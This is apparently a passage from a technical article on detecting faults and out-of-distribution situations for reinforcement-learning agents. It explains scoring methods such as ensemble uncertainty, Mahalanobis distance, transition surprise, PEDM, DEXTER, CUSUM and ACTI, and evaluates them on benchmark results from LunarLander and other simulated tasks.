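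A calculation shows why. A point inside the hull must lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 100 training points drawn at random, a new point from the same source falls within that range on one coordinate with probability 99/101, or about 98%. With 100 independent coordinates, it falls within the range on all of them with probability (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The hull is far smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so the probability of landing inside the hull is much lower.

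Camera images have thousands of dimensions, so an image-based detector that defined "new" as outside the convex hull of the training data would flag almost every step, even during normal operation.

However, this shows only that the hull is a poor boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test points come from the same distribution, so a point outside the hull is not evidence of a shift. Distance from the hull can still be informative, since *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull of the training images but much closer to it than random points do.

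Another reply is to define the distribution over relevant features. In the kitchen, these might be whether the door is open, where the fruit is and which fruit the instruction names. There are only a few combinations, so an agent can see most of them in training, and the reworded kitchen then counts as in distribution. But a network doesn't necessarily learn such a short list of features. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classifiers have to extrapolate significantly even in a learned space of 64 features.

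Training can only show which features were relevant in training. A network trained in the original kitchen can ignore the instruction, so a detector built on its features might classify the pear kitchen as in distribution. CoinRun provides some evidence for this, because the critic's value estimates showed no discernible response to a visible coin. A detector based on those estimates would have had little chance of detecting that the coin had moved. Keeping every feature avoids this problem but brings back the false alarms about new wording and new backgrounds. To flag the pear but not the refrigerator, a designer has to know something about the task that the training data don't contain.

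## How detectors score unfamiliar situations

Nobody can collect examples of every fault in advance, so researchers usually build detectors from normal episodes alone. They fit a model to some of these episodes, use it to compute an anomaly score at every later step, and choose a threshold from the scores of other normal episodes. Detectors differ mainly in what they score, which can be the output of the agent's own network, a single observation, a transition from one state to the next, or a longer stretch of behaviour.

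### Uncertainty in the agent's own network

The agent's own network can supply a score without a separate model. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a deep Q-network (DQN). They obtained T slightly different estimates ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T of the chosen action's return and used their variance as the score,

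z = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷᵢ)².

Estimates of 89, 90 and 91 give a score of 0.67, while estimates of 60, 90 and 120 give 600.

The estimates came from two methods, dropout and bootstrapping. With dropout, the network evaluates the same state ten times, each time with a random set of about 5% of its neurons switched off. With bootstrapping, the network has ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers, and each head learns from its own random fifth of the agent's experience. Both rely on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, so the estimates should agree where experience is plentiful.

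Sedlmeier and colleagues trained an agent on a 12-by-4 grid, with the agent starting in the left half and the goal in the right, and swapped the two halves for the test. Throughout training, the bootstrapped heads' estimates differed more from each other in the swapped grid than in the familiar one. The gap between the two grids grew when each head also had a fixed, untrained random network added to its output. With dropout, the variance was sometimes higher in the familiar grid, and it could even rise as the agent gained experience there. They cite an earlier explanation, that the randomness of dropout doesn't shrink as data accumulate. But a version that learns its own dropout rates did no better, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

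Even a perfect measure of this uncertainty would miss the sticky door. The agent has seen a closed fridge in every training episode, so all ten heads predict that opening it leads to the apple. If no special message appears on the screen after the failed pull, their predictions still agree.

Another score from the agent's own network is the entropy of its policy,

H = −Σ π(a | o) ln π(a | o),

with the sum running over the actions. It assumes that the agent chooses decisively in familiar situations and wavers in new ones. This can fail in both directions. A policy that splits evenly between two equally good commands, such as taking the apple and needlessly entering "open fridge" again, has an entropy of 0.69 in a completely familiar state. If the same agent enters the table kitchen and chooses "open fridge" with probability 0.99, its entropy is only 0.06, although it is about to look in the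 wrong place.

### Distance, density and reconstruction

Many detectors ignore the agent's network and compare each observation x with observations from normal episodes. The simplest common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the normal observations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. The small term λI keeps the matrix invertible.

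Suppose a spacecraft's height and speed of descent are both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9 because it descends faster when it is higher up. If both readings are 1, the score is 1.05. If the height is 1 and the speed is −1, each reading is just as far from its mean, but the score is 20 because the spacecraft rarely descends that slowly at that height.

The score treats normal observations as one roughly elliptical cloud. If a robot passes a pillar on the left in half of its episodes and on the right in the other half, its average position is inside the pillar. A robot that crashed into the pillar would then get a score of 0, the lowest possible.

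Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n normal observations xᵢ and adding them up,

p̂(x) = (1 / (nhᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),  z = −ln(p̂(x) + ε),

where d is the number of readings and ε prevents the logarithm of zero. The inside of the pillar would now have a low density and a high score. The method depends on a good choice of h and needs far more data as d grows. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to 30 episodes of a lunar lander, each with at most 500 steps, which gives no more than 15,000 observations. A lander's observation has eight readings. Dividing each reading's range into just ten parts would create 100 million cells, nearly all of them empty.

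A more basic problem is that rare observations can be normal. In two of the robotic tasks that Haider and colleagues used, the robot moves briefly from its starting position to a stable one and stays there for the rest of the episode. The opening movement makes up a small share of the data, so density-based detectors gave it higher anomaly scores than the disturbances that came later, and several of them had an AUROC well below 0.5.

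An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on normal observations. The encoder f compresses an observation into a short code and the decoder g tries to restore it. The score is the error,

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

This method relies on a network trained only on normal data restoring abnormal data badly, which does not always happen. Suppose two thermometers always agree and only show temperatures between 0 and 1 in the training data. A linear autoencoder that can store only one number can store their average and copy it into both places. If one thermometer then shows 0 and the other 1, the autoencoder restores both as 0.5, for an error of 0.5. If both show 50, the error is 0, because the autoencoder has learned only that the thermometers agree, which can hold far outside the training range.

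### A surprise score for the kitchen

All of these scores can miss a familiar observation that follows the wrong action, such as the closed fridge after a pull. A transition score can catch this because it measures how likely the next state was, given the current state and action.

For a version of the kitchen without the pear, this needs only counting. Suppose the agent opened the fridge 100 times in training, found the apple 98 times and found the fridge empty twice. The detector estimates each probability as a share of the counts and scores a transition by its surprise,

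P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),  z = −ln P(s′ | s, a),

where N counts how often each event occurred.

| What the agent finds | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.98 | −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02 |
| Empty fridge | 0.02 | −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 |

A result that never occurred in training, such as a door that won't open, would have infinite surprise. Designers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every count. With 1 added to the count for each of the three results, the stuck door scores −ln(1/103), or about 4.6.

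This alarm can come only after the agent has opened the fridge, because the formula contains the next state s′. If the apple is on the table, the agent has used one of its three commands by then, and the remaining two are enough to take the apple if the alarm leads to a change of plan. The delay would matter more if opening the fridge did irreversible damage.

Surprise also depends on how many normal results there are. Suppose a screen on the fridge door shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures after each pull. Every picture is normal, but each has a surprise of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, which is higher than that of the empty fridge. High surprise is therefore not a reliable sign of an abnormal result whenever normal results are numerous and unpredictable.

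### Prediction error of a learned transition model

Counting doesn't work for a robot with continuous sensors, which almost never returns to exactly the same state. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues replaces the counts with neural networks that predict the next state. It works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 50 normal episodes. Ninety per cent of the data is for fitting and the rest is for setting the threshold.
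2. Five networks each learn from their own resampled version of the fitting data. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state.
3. At each step in use, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in total.
4. Once the agent has acted, the detector compares the real next state with all 1,000 guesses. The score is the smallest error.

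In symbols,

z = min over all guesses ŝ of (1/d) Σⱼ (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ)²,

where s′ is the real next state and the sum runs over its d readings. Haider and colleagues found the minimum more effective than the mean, median or maximum, since one correct guess is enough to show that a result is normal. In theory, a detector that drew enough guesses would eventually hit any state by chance and give every anomaly a score near 0. They saw no sign of this with 200 guesses per network.

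Suppose the four guesses for the next position of a robot arm are 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63. If the arm reaches 0.60, the score is 0. If a weak motor leaves it at 0.52, the score is (0.58 − 0.52)² = 0.0036. The spread of the guesses is the same in both cases.

This is why a score based only on disagreement between networks can fail. The usual formula is

z = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where ŝₘ is the prediction of network m and s̄ is the average of all M predictions. It contains the state and the action but not the real next state, so in the arm example it can't register the weak motor until the arm reaches a position where the networks disagree. Haider and colleagues tried a version of this score and it did consistently worse than the scores based on prediction error. They suggest that the networks often make the same confident mistake about an unfamiliar state.

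They also tried scoring the real next state by its likelihood under the predicted distributions, which resembles the surprise score in the kitchen. This did worse than sampling in most of their tasks, especially those with many readings. With many readings, even a normal state can have an extremely low likelihood, so tiny prediction errors change it drastically.

PEDM assumes a fault will show up as an unusual error in a single step. The time-correlated noise of Nasvytis and colleagues violates this assumption because it makes errors persist without making them larger. PEDM also assumes the agent observes the whole state. If the fridge door sticks only on cold days and the detector has no thermometer, the model can at best learn how often the door sticks overall.

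### Setting a threshold from normal runs

Setting the score that triggers an alarm requires normal episodes that the model was not fitted to. A model's errors are usually smaller on the data it was fitted to, so a threshold based on those errors would be too low. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues reserved 20 normal episodes for setting thresholds and, for nearly every detector, used the 95th percentile of the scores. By design, about 5% of normal steps exceed this threshold, which means about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode.

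Setting the threshold at the highest normal score is stricter, but that score depends on how much data the designer has. Haider and colleagues compared it with the mean normal score using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most anomalies and most of its alarms are correct. On a simulated pole-balancing task, the highest score gave an F1 of 0.92 and the mean gave 0.62. On a simulated running robot, the highest score gave 0.60 and the mean gave 0.83. They attribute the reversal to the length of the validation episodes, which was 200 steps for the pole and 1,000 for the runner. Longer episodes contain more extreme peaks, and a single peak can raise the threshold so far that most anomalies stay below it.

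Another difficulty in the kitchen example is that normal fridge openings have only two possible scores, 0.02 and 3.9, so no threshold on a single opening gives a false-alarm rate of, say, 0.5%. A threshold between the two scores raises a false alarm in 2% of normal openings, and a threshold above 3.9 never responds to an empty fridge.

All of these rules depend on future normal episodes resembling the calibration episodes, so they don't control the number of false alarms under harmless new conditions. The reworded kitchen could set off a text-based detector at every step, even after careful calibration on the old wording.

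### The conformal guarantee

Prashant and colleagues attach a guarantee to their detector's threshold. The detector uses an ensemble of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state s₂ into a code, then reconstructs s₂ from that code and the previous state s₁. The score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The action isn't an input because the trained policy determines it from s₁. Since each network receives the real s₂, the detector relies on the same assumption as an ordinary autoencoder, that it will reconstruct only familiar cases well.

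The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new score against earlier ones. In its standard use, conformal prediction limits false alarms. If a new normal error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration errors, it has about a 5% chance of exceeding their 95th percentile. This holds for any model and any error distribution, and it requires no knowledge of anomalies.

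Prashant and colleagues instead promise a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, where the user chooses the confidence parameter δ. They sort the n normal errors from lowest to highest and use the one at position δ × n as the threshold. For δ = 0.05, this is the 5th percentile. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold.

With a single network, about 95% of normal errors lie above the detection threshold, which is their 5th percentile. If anomalous errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, at least 95% of them will lie above it too, as guaranteed. But the detector would also flag 95% of normal transitions. Raising δ to 0.95 would reduce these false alarms to 5%, but would guarantee detection of only 5% of anomalies.

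Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-positive rate and use the ensemble to reduce it. If the five networks made independent errors, all five would exceed the threshold on 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of normal transitions. The same calculation applies to anomalies that score no higher than normal transitions, so the guaranteed detection rate also falls to about 77%. If the errors were dependent in the worst possible way, it could fall to 75%. The threshold alone therefore doesn't guarantee the stated rate of 1 − δ for the ensemble.

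The guarantee assumes a large and representative calibration set. Even with such a set, it can't ensure that the detector will catch anomalies, because normal data can't show that anomalous errors will be large. Delayed observations, for instance, may be easy to restore and so produce small errors. Consecutive steps of an episode also resemble each other, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. The experiments measured AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, so they don't establish whether the guarantee holds at a particular threshold. The detector may still rank transitions well, but a safety engineer should not treat the guarantee as a known detection rate for new faults.

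### Features of a stretch of time

To catch faults that no single step reveals, a detector can score a window of recent observations. Consider two windows of sensor errors:

- 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1
- 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1

Both windows have a mean of 0, and every error has a size of 1. Multiplying each error by the next and adding the products gives −1 for the first window and 3 for the second. The higher total shows that errors in the second window tend to keep the same sign from one step to the next.

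DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, computes many such statistics. For each sensor, it takes the last ten values and uses a standard software library to extract 794 features, including the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, correlations between earlier and later values, and properties of the frequency spectrum. It then passes each sensor's features to a separate isolation forest.

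An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and splits the data at a random value. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. Among the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, a random first cut between the lowest and the highest isolates 9.0 with a probability of 96%, whereas 1.2 always needs at least two cuts. The fewer cuts a window needs on average, the higher its score. DEXTER then averages over the m sensors,

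z_t = (1/m) Σ IFⱼ(features of sensor j over the last W steps),

where IFⱼ is the score from the forest for sensor j and W is 10.

Nobody has to specify in advance what a fault will look like, but to be detected, the fault has to change some statistic of one sensor within a ten-step window. If two sensors each behave normally but no longer move together, separate forests can miss the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues leave noise that is correlated across sensors to future work. Averaging the forests' scores can also hide a local fault. In a robot with 20 sensors, if one forest's score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the rest don't change, the overall score rises by only 0.025. In the kitchen, where an episode lasts at most three commands, the ten-step window would never fill.

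DEEDEE, by Aljaafari and colleagues, keeps the windows and the forests but replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the rest of the window,

k = s · exp(−Σ (x_w − xᵢ)² / σ²),

with the sum running over the earlier values xᵢ. The constants s and σ set the scale of the feature. The paper's abstract calls this a similarity to a summary of the training data, but the formula uses only values from the current window. Training data come in when the forests learn which combinations of mean and similarity are normal.

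Neither feature depends on the order of the earlier values, and Aljaafari and colleagues say it is an open question why DEEDEE detects time-correlated noise. Part of the answer may be that persistent errors push the mean of the window far from zero, even though each error has its usual size. If ten errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.32, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel out. If each error still has a standard deviation of 1 but has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.92.

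DEEDEE could miss a fault that rearranged the earlier values in a window without changing the latest one, because both features would stay the same. Unlike DEXTER, DEEDEE also needs a separate set of episodes for tuning σ, but it trains in about two seconds on a task where DEXTER takes 20 minutes.

### Accumulated evidence

A window forgets everything older than its first step. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of whatever score another detector produces,

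g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is the score at step t, ν is its average in normal episodes and k is a small allowance. The total rises when scores are higher than usual and otherwise falls back towards zero.

In the kitchen, the average normal surprise is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3.9, or about 0.1. With an allowance of 0.4, each opening adds its surprise minus 0.5 to the total. Suppose the designer sets the alarm to go off when the total reaches 5 and carries the total over from one episode to the next.

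| Opening | Result | Surprise | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Empty | 3.91 | 3.41 |
| 3 | Apple | 0.02 | 2.93 |
| 4 | Apple | 0.02 | 2.45 |
| 5 | Empty | 3.91 | 5.86, alarm |

The alarm goes off after two empty fridges within a few openings, but not after only one. Finding an apple in eight openings in a row resets the total to zero. In a normal kitchen, the alarm goes off in roughly one opening in 600, compared with one in 50 for a threshold on single openings. However, it also responds later to real changes. If somebody permanently moves the apple to the table, the detector doesn't respond until the second empty fridge, so the first episode ends without a warning.

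CUSUM is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific hypotheses as data arrive. If the alternative hypothesis is that the apple is in the fridge only half of the time, an empty fridge adds ln(0.5/0.02), or about 3.2, to the evidence for that hypothesis, and finding the apple subtracts about 0.67. These steps are similar to those in the table, where an empty fridge adds 3.4 and finding the apple subtracts 0.48. Choosing an allowance therefore has much the same effect as choosing which change to look for.

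DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to DEXTER's scores, without an allowance. To set the threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest running total in each held-out normal episode and, for a target of 1% false alarms, use the 99th percentile of these maxima. This controls the share of episodes with a false alarm, which is often more useful to an operator than the share of steps. With fewer than 100 episodes, the 99th percentile is close to the highest value observed.

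The published pseudocode also computes the running total differently in calibration and in use. During calibration, the total can fall below zero, but in use the detector resets it to zero whenever that would happen. The total can therefore climb higher in use than in calibration, even with identical scores. If the real code follows the pseudocode, the threshold will be too low and false alarms will exceed the target.

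CUSUM assumes that normal scores stay around the same average and that faults last. A model's errors often grow towards the end of an episode, even when nothing is wrong. If the normal score rose from 0.1 to 0.6 late in an episode, each step would add 0.1 to the total and the alarm would sound after about 50 steps. CUSUM can also miss a brief fault. One transition with a surprise of 5 would raise the total only to 4.5, and normal steps would then reduce it.

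### Forward and backward likelihoods

In every prediction-based score, a large error may mean that something is wrong or only that the transition was hard to predict. Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), introduced by Mittag and colleagues, tries to separate these cases by predicting each transition in both directions.

Its forward model q_f predicts the change in state from the current state and action. Its backward model q_r starts from the next state and the same action and predicts the change that leads back. The detector measures how far each prediction is from the real change and, by treating the errors as normally distributed, converts them into likelihoods. The contrast between them is

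i_t = ln q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − ln q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

The hope is that a merely difficult transition will be difficult in both directions, so the difficulty cancels out. Suppose the contrast is normally about 1.

| Transition | Forward log-likelihood | Backward log-likelihood | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and normal | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Difficult but normal | −6 | −7 | 1 |
| Anomaly that breaks the pattern | −9 | −4 | −5 |
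| Anomaly equally odd in both directions | −9 | −10 | 1 |

Unlike ACTI, a detector that used only the forward likelihood would flag the second transition. But ACTI relies on the assumption that shared difficulty is harmless, so it would miss the fourth transition, where that assumption is false.

An anomaly can push the contrast either up or down. ACTI therefore measures its distance from the usual value at the same time step and averages over the last L = 20 steps,

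z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t),  S_t = average of z over the last 20 steps.

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t in normal episodes. Comparing each contrast with normal values from the same step removes the usual rise and fall of scores within an episode, which could otherwise cause errors in a detector such as CUSUM.

The action a_t is the one the agent commanded, even if a jammed motor does something else. The detector can therefore identify the jam by comparing the result with what the command should have produced. Mittag and colleagues also tested a version without actions, which was slightly less accurate and took about six steps longer to raise an alarm.

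Mittag and colleagues tested whether the backward model was useful by building ACTI-Forward, a control that leaves it out. ACTI-Forward starts from −ln q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and uses the same calibration and averaging as the full ACTI. Apart from the calibration and averaging, it is the kitchen's surprise score with a neural network in place of the counts. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from the full ACTI's, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. They recommend the simpler version.

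They suggest two reasons why the backward model adds so little. Calibration at each time step may already remove much of the difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. Both models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be closely related. The sticky door is a simple case where the backward direction is uninformative. If the door is closed after the command "open fridge", it was certainly closed before, so the backward probability is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the contrast is just the forward term.

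In tests with medium-strength faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps made ACTI more accurate but delayed its alarms by about four steps. Averaging also dilutes brief faults, since one step with a z of 10 raises the average by only 0.5.

Calibration by time step can, in principle, miss faults because it assumes that a given step falls in a similar phase of every episode. If a robot sometimes waits 30 steps for a door to open, it will be waiting at step 40 in some episodes and walking in others. The normal range at that step will then be wide, and a fault may fall within it.

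## How well detectors perform

Every detector in the previous section assumes something about what faults look like, and experiments test how often that assumption holds. In most of these experiments, researchers take a trained agent, introduce a known fault at a known step, and check whether the anomaly scores rise. Because they know when the fault began, they can label every step as normal or anomalous and compute an AUROC.

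### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on two simple physics tasks and the video game Pong. They multiplied or divided constants such as gravity and pole length by up to 10 in one physics task and up to 20 in the other. In Pong, they blurred or corrupted the images. They then kept the versions in which the trained agent failed. The detectors measured how much repeated estimates from the agent's network disagreed.

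The headline scores are the best of five trials. When the pole in a balancing task was four times its usual length, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 in its best trial but averaged 0.883. DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off connections rather than neurons, scored from 0.693 to 0.992 under eight times normal gravity. In the other physics task, a swinging pendulum, no method averaged above 0.69, even though the changes were large.

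Later benchmarks added more kinds of fault. According to Aljaafari and colleagues, Danesh and Fern introduced tests with sensors that shut down, drift or lose calibration, as well as tests with wind or changes to the agent's body. Haider and colleagues, who developed the detector PEDM, added tests that corrupt the agent's actions or alter the physics.

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that these benchmarks mostly used independent noise or constant changes, which a detector can often catch from a single transition. In their tests with time-correlated noise, PEDM was close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.51 when the observation was pure noise, 0.59 when the noise affected an agent's sensors, and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Their own detector, DEXTER, had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests, but it still did poorly in some, scoring between 0.51 and 0.70 for a robot arm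 whose state was noisy.

On the older kind of fault, whether PEDM or DEXTER did better depended on how severe the fault was. Nasvytis and colleagues tested ten faults, each in a minor and a severe form. PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe faults, and DEXTER on nine of the ten minor ones. Oddly, DEXTER usually scored lower on a fault's severe form than on its minor form. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness on severe faults to the ten-step window it needs before it can respond.

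Aljaafari and colleagues report that their detector, DEEDEE, is about five percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors, while being much simpler and using roughly 600 times less computation. Neither of the two large comparisons published since includes DEEDEE.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues published the first of these comparisons, OOD-RL-Bench, in July 2026. Its results come from a single policy that had learned to land reliably in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently using a main engine and two side engines. The researchers ran eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 episodes per fault. Each fault began at step 166 of an episode with at most 500 steps.

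PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, at 0.874. A detector called time-series features, which scores simple statistics of a window of recent observations, came second with 0.839. Kernel density estimation averaged 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.649. CUSUM, the running total of past scores, averaged 0.495, which is no better than chance. The next table gives the best of the eight detectors for each fault.

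| Fault | What it does | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds random errors to every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Correlation break | Shuffles some readings in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Sets readings to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Shifts all readings and makes them vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 |
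| Dynamics scaling | Enlarges every change of state | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats an earlier engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Enlarges changes of state more and more over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Observation delay | Shows an earlier observation | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Enlarges changes of state only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

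These figures overstate how well a single detector chosen in advance would perform. Time-series features, for example, scored 0.533 on delayed observations and 0.489 on action-dependent dynamics.

Noise is easy to detect because at every step it adds jumps that a real spacecraft could not make. A delay shows up only as a mismatch between the reading and the command, and even PEDM, which takes the command into account, often has little evidence of a delay. If the lander fires the same engine for many steps in a row, a reading from a few steps ago still fits the current command.

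Action-dependent dynamics are difficult partly because of how the benchmark labels steps. It counts every step after the onset as anomalous, but the physics change only on steps when the main engine fires. Suppose this happens on a share q of the steps, and a detector scores all of those above every normal step and scores the rest like normal steps. Its AUROC is then

q + ½(1 − q) = (1 + q)/2.

If the main engine fires on 30% of steps, this otherwise perfect detector scores only 0.65. The limit isn't strict, because an altered step leaves the lander in a different place, which can affect later scores. But a score of 0.636 may be due as much to how rarely the fault acts as to the detector's weakness.

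Kernel density estimation does well on the stuck actuator because a lander with a stuck engine soon ends up in unusual positions. The method ignores actions, so it can't detect that the engine failed to follow a command. Mittag and colleagues warn against taking this result as evidence that the detector identifies actuator faults.

Detection performance depends on the size of a fault as well as its kind. PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting of dynamics scaling to 0.927 at the strongest, so an AUROC for a type of fault means little unless the fault's size is given too.

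A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm. PEDM took an average of 272 steps to raise one, out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal episodes. With action-dependent dynamics, it never raised an alarm. The detector that uses time-series features took 49 steps on average. For dynamics scaling, PEDM had a slightly higher AUROC than the time-series detector (0.927 versus 0.899), but it took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27.

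### Scores that drift during an episode

An AUROC can be very misleading if it is computed in the most obvious way, by comparing the scores after a fault with the scores before it in the same episode. Scores often rise as an episode goes on, whether or not there is a fault.

In one example, a detector's score rises by 1 at each step of a normal run. In a second run, a fault begins at step 3 and adds 0.5 to the score.

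| Step | Normal run | Run with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

In the run with a fault, both later scores are higher than both earlier ones, so the AUROC is 1. Treating step 3 of the normal run as the start of a fault also gives an AUROC of 1, so the detector seems perfect even though there was no fault to detect.

The matched-time comparison avoids this as follows:

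1. Run the agent without a fault and record the anomaly scores.
2. Run it again from the same random seed, this time with the fault.
3. Discard all steps before the onset of the fault from both runs.
4. Compute the AUROC from the remaining scores, treating those from the faulty run as anomalous and those from the normal run as normal.

In the example, the anomalous scores are 3.5 and 4.5, and the normal scores are 3 and 4. The anomalous score is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the second run has no fault, both sets of scores are 3 and 4, and the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

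In the example, the fault raised every score it affected, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the normal score at step 4 is higher than the anomalous score at step 3. Matching prevents drift from inflating a detector's AUROC, but drift can still obscure a real difference between normal and anomalous scores.

In OOD-RL-Bench, the correction greatly lowered the score of Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly a stretch of the agent's path separates from similar stretches in normal episodes. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps within an episode, but 0.539 when they matched times. It scored 0.812 on normal runs with a pretend fault. PEDM fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Comparing steps within episodes can also understate a detector's performance, as it would for kernel density estimation, which scored 0.376 on the normal runs.

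Mittag and colleagues repeated the check with pretend faults on 15 detectors in their later study of ACTI, the detector that combines forward and backward predictions. Eight of the 15, including PEDM, CUSUM, time-series features and ACTI, significantly "detected" faults in completely normal runs. All 15 also passed a separate test of whether they responded to real faults, so the artefact exaggerated their performance but did not account for all of it.

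Comparing runs at matched times is useful only for evaluating detectors, because in real use nobody has a normal twin of the current episode. If the fault affects the agent while it acts, the two runs also drift apart, and by step 300 one lander may be hovering while the other is tumbling. The AUROC then measures how well the detector responds to all the effects of the fault, which may be easier to detect than the fault itself.

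### Six environments and fifteen detectors

The ACTI study covers six environments: LunarLander, a swinging arm, three simulated bodies that run or walk, and a small version of the video game Breakout. For each environment, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies and repeated the entire procedure with each one, including fitting the detectors. This gives a broader basis for ranking detectors than a single policy for a single game.

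Before running any detector, they also set five strengths for each fault, based on how much it changed the recorded data. This prevents researchers from choosing, even unconsciously, the strengths that suit their own method.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives when 95% of anomalous steps are caught | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
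| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead over PEDM was statistically significant for AUROC and false positives, but not for the time until the alarm. The AUROC lead was largest for the weakest faults (0.923 versus 0.827) and shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 for the strongest. ACTI also scored each transition more than 100 times faster than PEDM.

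PEDM's alarms came far sooner here than in OOD-RL-Bench. The faults were different, and the threshold was lower, at the 95th percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, which makes a delay of 11 or 12 steps less impressive.

The backward model that motivated ACTI brought no demonstrable benefit. The version without it did significantly better on the area under the precision-recall curve, a related metric that gives more weight to whether the flagged steps are really anomalous. A version with only the backward model performed about as well as the full detector. These results don't prove that the versions are equivalent, but they give no reason to train two models instead of one. Mittag and colleagues say that, without this control, they would have credited the backward model with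 the detector's top ranking.

Other parts of the design did help. For faults of medium strength, averaging the scores over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and calibrating them separately at each time step raised it by 0.009. This calibration also triggered the alarm about 16 steps earlier. Including the agent's actions raised the AUROC by 0.010. In an earlier pilot with one policy and comparisons within episodes, the apparent gain from including actions was about 0.09.

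ACTI's average of 0.958 covers only four faults (sensor noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator), because only these produced well-behaved effects in all six environments. All four were fairly easy to detect in OOD-RL-Bench, and three corrupt the recorded readings after the agent has finished its episode. The average does not cover delays or changes to the dynamics.

Of the 54 combinations of environment and fault that the researchers considered, 24 went into the average, 15 qualified only for separate reporting, and 15 dropped out. The separate results are much more mixed:

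- Shuffled readings in Breakout and in one of the walking bodies gave ACTI an AUROC of 0.99.
- Dynamics scaling gave it 0.96 on the swinging arm but 0.81 in LunarLander.
- Delayed observations gave it about 0.68 in both environments where this fault qualified.
- Action-dependent dynamics gave it 0.89 in Breakout and 0.63 on the swinging arm, where no detector exceeded 0.65.

In Breakout, the version of ACTI without actions scored 0.90, slightly higher than the version with them, even though the action-dependent dynamics were meant to show the value of taking actions into account. A likely reason is that the policies were nearly deterministic, so the state was already enough to predict the agent's action.

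The study provides good evidence that a calibrated prediction model detects corrupted sensors and stuck motors well across several kinds of task, but much weaker evidence that it detects delays or altered physics.

### How many alarms are real

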